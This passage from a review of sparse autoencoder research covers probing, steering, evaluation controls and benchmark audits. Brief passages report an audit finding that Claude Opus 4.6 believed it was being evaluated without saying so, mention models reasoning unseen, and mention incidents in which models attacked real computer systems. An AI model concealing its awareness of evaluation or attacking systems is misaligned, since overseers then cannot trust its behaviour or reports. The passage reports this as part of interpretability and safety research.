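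Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful requests to a model. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and tested them on prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. A linear probe on the activations scored an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

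Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The researchers could not tell whether better SAEs would fix this. "Harmful intent" may be a fuzzy mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.

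### Steering

*Steering* means editing a model's activations to change what it writes. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether a steering method can make a model answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. A simple method takes the average activation for text in the target language, subtracts the average for other text, and adds the difference to the model's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this method scored 84.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the same calculation with SAE latents scored 42.3.

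The gap is large, but the SAE may not account for all of it. The simple method's best setting was at layer 20 and the SAE's was at layer 25, and the two methods were tested on different sets of layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the simple pipeline did better as a whole, but that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the SAE.

How well SAEs steer a model also depends on which latents are used. On AxBench, an earlier benchmark, simple baselines had steered models better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that this was partly because the latents were poorly labelled. They matched latents to topics using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches that also affected the model's output, and set the steering strength for each latent separately. SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small update to the model's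 weights, but still worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

This is a fair correction to the earlier result, but keeping only the best matches favours topics for which the SAE has a good latent. The method also needs labelled data, so it loses much of the advantage of learning a dictionary without labels.

Some results are positive. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which ablating SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues regard most such successes as niche or contrived.

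A model's own neurons are an even simpler alternative, because they need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that well-chosen MLP neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. At detecting harmful text, these neurons usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in a well-known image model. After ordinary changes to the architecture, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He thinks the same is true of language models, but presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the original reason for using SAEs largely disappears.

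### Finding concepts nobody has named

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted. That favours probes, because an SAE has to represent every concept at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Peng and others, note that a reusable dictionary can still help with exploration, when researchers have not yet defined a target.

In the harmful-intent study, for example, the harmless training prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues noticed this because one of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks, and they doubt they would have found the problem with linear probes alone. They then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison slightly understates the value of the SAEs.

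Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent for punctuation separated the two classes well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could find the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. An SAE is still more convenient for this because it separates the differences between two datasets into many latents, while a probe gives only one direction.

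By 2026, other methods competed with SAEs in this role too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can also help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Exploration is a better use for SAEs than classification, but these alternatives weaken the case for using SAEs in particular.

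### Changes of priority at the laboratories

After the harmful-intent study and similar results elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team reduced its basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained model behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with Nanda and six other colleagues, describes a broader change by December 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for AI safety.

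Anthropic was still working on SAEs in 2026, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs from its fellowship programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, Lindsey reported, the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

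One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly. Another is the growing need to investigate why models misbehave, including in recent incidents where they attacked real computer systems. The change concerns the team's whole research agenda and is not a judgment about SAEs in particular.

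## Tests with known answers, random controls and repeated measurements

An SAE can beat or lose to a simple probe whether or not it has found the model's own features. Because nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers judge SAEs by proxies such as reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores. From 2024 on, several groups tested these proxies using cases with known answers, partly random SAEs and repeated measurements.

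### A task with known variables

The IOI task comes close to having an answer key, because earlier work had established what GPT-2 Small needs to keep track of. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, a project that MATS supported, used three attributes of each prompt: the correct answer, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first. They then built a dictionary by averaging. The direction for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

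$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

One changes the answer from Mary to Alice by subtracting the Mary direction and adding the Alice direction. This supervised dictionary preserved the model's performance and allowed precise edits, so it shows roughly what a good SAE should achieve.

An SAE might represent the task in another way that works just as well, so Makelov and colleagues tested whether removing one latent and adding another could make the same edit, rather than requiring the SAE's latents to match theirs. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by overwriting the whole activation, without having separated the attributes.

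Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary at this test. Gated and TopK SAEs came close to it, especially when the researchers picked the best latents for each edit regardless of what they seemed to mean. But these SAEs had the advantage of training only on IOI prompts, and the TopK version used exactly three latents per activation, one for each attribute. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse still, and their reconstructions did not preserve the model's performance on the task. The study shows that an SAE can separate the right variables under favourable conditions, but not that a general-purpose SAE does.

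### Planted features

Artificial data lets researchers compare the features an SAE learns with the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. They scored reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

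When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when its latents don't match the features' directions.

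In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. These percentages understate how much the SAEs captured, because with the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The rarest features appear about once in 300,000 activations. An SAE that misses them loses little accuracy, but a rare feature may be what a safety researcher is looking for.

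The test is also unusually densely packed, with one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs that the same team trained on a real model mostly had one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions. Recovery also depends heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98% to 23% when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. TopK's success with planted features is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on language models, where nobody knows the right number of active latents.

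Related concepts cause a further error called *absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on specific cases because a more specialised latent already includes the general concept. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the text mentions a dog. Two separate latents would have a total strength of 2. A single "dog" latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the L1 penalty. The "animal" latent then activates on cats and horses but not on dogs. Its label looks right on most examples, but a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model does not treat dogs as animals.

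### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with SAEs whose training was restricted. In the *frozen decoder* version, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values. In the *frozen encoder* version, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and only its threshold and dictionary direction can change. The *soft-frozen decoder* version lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at least 0.8. If the usual scores measured how well an SAE has learned real features, the fully trained SAEs should score much higher than the restricted ones.

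The abstract reports close results: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
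| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing accuracy, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, and with five latents the soft-frozen version's gain over guessing is only about 64% of the trained SAE's. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing, across all the models, layers and designs tested with three training seeds.

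The editing score comes from a benchmark called RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, so the similarity of their scores there means very little.

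In a baseline with a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each of the 73,728 latents should fire. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, so a good result for this baseline shows that these scores do not measure the quality of the dictionary directions. It does not show that a trained SAE's directions are wrong.

The soft-frozen version has even more freedom. Let *s* be a latent's random starting direction and *f* a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

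$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1. Its cosine with *s* is 0.8, so the rule allows it, and its cosine with *f* is 0.6. Unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out close alignment, but a latent can still turn a long way towards a feature.

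They also tried stricter limits. When each latent had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it could reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a feature at right angles to that start. The editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 when similar random directions were frozen. So learning does raise the score, but a small turn is enough for most of the gain. This supports their main complaint, that a high score is not proof that latents match features. They present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs, and I think the data support that narrower claim.

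There appears to be no published reply as of December 2026, but results from other controls are mixed. In the IOI study, SAEs with frozen decoders were significantly worse at editing than trained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scores latents for an image model against human labels, and one of its scores drops to near zero for an untrained SAE. However, an untrained SAE is an easier control to beat than a partly trained one.

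Another option is to randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap et al. did this with Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. One likely reason is that such SAEs still learn latents for single tokens, which are very easy to describe. Bricken and colleagues also found single-token latents when they used a model with shuffled weights.

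### Training the same SAE again

If latents are features of the model, SAEs that differ only in their random starting point should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of latents were shared between such runs, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order to see which latents recurred. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run's SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Stability varied with the model, the layer and the type of SAE, so the lower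 figure from 2025 need not contradict these results. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. They fire less often than stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. They are also more likely to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

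The unstable latents are not simply noise, since those from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 reliably, but a latent in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and each run learns a different set. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

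Recurrence is also better than automatic descriptions at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable, although many still got high interpretability scores. Checking for recurrence should also detect soft-frozen SAEs. If two of their latents start from unrelated directions and turn as far as they can towards the same feature, they have a cosine similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is much too low to count as a match.

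Stability does not prove that a latent is real. Every run minimises the same loss, so an error that lowers the loss, such as absorption, could recur as reliably as a true feature. Choosing the most stable SAE can also mean accepting less accurate reconstruction. At similar sparsity, standard L1 SAEs had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs.

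### An audit of SAEBench

Most new SAE designs rely on SAEBench, a suite of tests published in 2025, to show that they improve on older ones. Chanin, who helped to create it, audited six of its scores:

- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on a few latents and measures its accuracy on five datasets.
- *Sae-probes* does the same on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes the classifiers more carefully.
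- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are ablated.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to one probe, such as a probe for one profession, and checks that the damage to probes for other professions is smaller.
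- *Autointerp* measures how well automatic descriptions of randomly chosen latents predict when they fire.
- *RAVEL* is the editing test with Paris and Japan.

Chanin first ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.9*s* for the difference to be reliable. This threshold is 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents, where the average score is 0.80. For TPP with 50 ablated latents, it is 0.083 and the average score is 0.094, so one SAE would need almost twice the other's score. For sparse probing with a single latent, the threshold is 0.035, while Korznikov's trained and frozen-decoder SAEs differed by 0.03 on that score. Korznikov's figures average three training runs, so the threshold does not apply to them directly, but the test is clearly poor at detecting a difference of that size.

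Next, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some of them arranged in hierarchies, and checked whether better SAEs scored higher. Sparse probing scores generally rose with true quality. In one set of tasks, their rank correlation with how closely the latents matched the true features was 0.82. But on simple tasks, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of about zero. On SCR, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 500 latents were ablated, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so this part of the audit could not cover them.

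Chanin tracked TPP and SCR while training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. At SCR's usual setting, the score also fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin advises against using either score.

The harder test used four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times. Counting each setting of a test as a separate metric, only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the others were two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's main score. On nine of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best in each round of training. Sae-probes was the most reliable test overall, but even its scores differed only slightly between these variants. If a paper trains one SAE of each kind and reports a small improvement on SAEBench, the improvement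 may be due to chance. The audit of training covered only one language model, so the count could differ for others.

A high RAVEL score does not show that an SAE's latents match the model's features. The benchmark's main score barely changed when Chanin reran it, and it could separate similar SAEs, but soft-frozen SAEs scored as well as fully trained ones.

### Saying which claim is being tested

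Lamsiyah and colleagues respond to these problems by separating four claims. *Recoverability* means the SAE finds the structure it was meant to find, which researchers can check directly only when they already know it. *Semantic interpretability* means a latent's description predicts its behaviour, including on difficult counterexamples. *Mechanistic faithfulness* means the explanation identifies computations the original model uses. *Behavioural utility* means the SAE helps with a stated task.

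An edit can successfully control a model's output yet give the wrong explanation of how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which an edit changed a model's answer as intended. The edited direction combined a part that carried the concept but did not affect the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit connected the two, creating a route that the model had not been using.

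Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead start from the purpose of a dictionary. They want each latent to be an "atomic interpretable unit", a basic item to which a researcher can attribute part of a model's behaviour. From this they derive five requirements: one latent per concept, one concept per latent, no missing concepts, no dead latents, and few active latents on any input. These are necessary conditions in their framework, but meeting them does not show that the model uses a latent.

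Their main practical complaint is that existing tests count all latents equally, although a few contribute much of the total activation. They instead give a language model a latent's description and three texts, and ask it to rank the texts by how strongly the latent fires on each. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the rankings were right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and did not appear for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs, but it is a concern because researchers are most likely to meet the high-contributing latents when they trace a model's behaviour.

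The same latents were also more often redundant. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". They rarely fire together, but their dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had a very similar effect on its predictions. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. Descriptions based on when each latent fires would be accurate but different, and would not show that the two have nearly the same effect.
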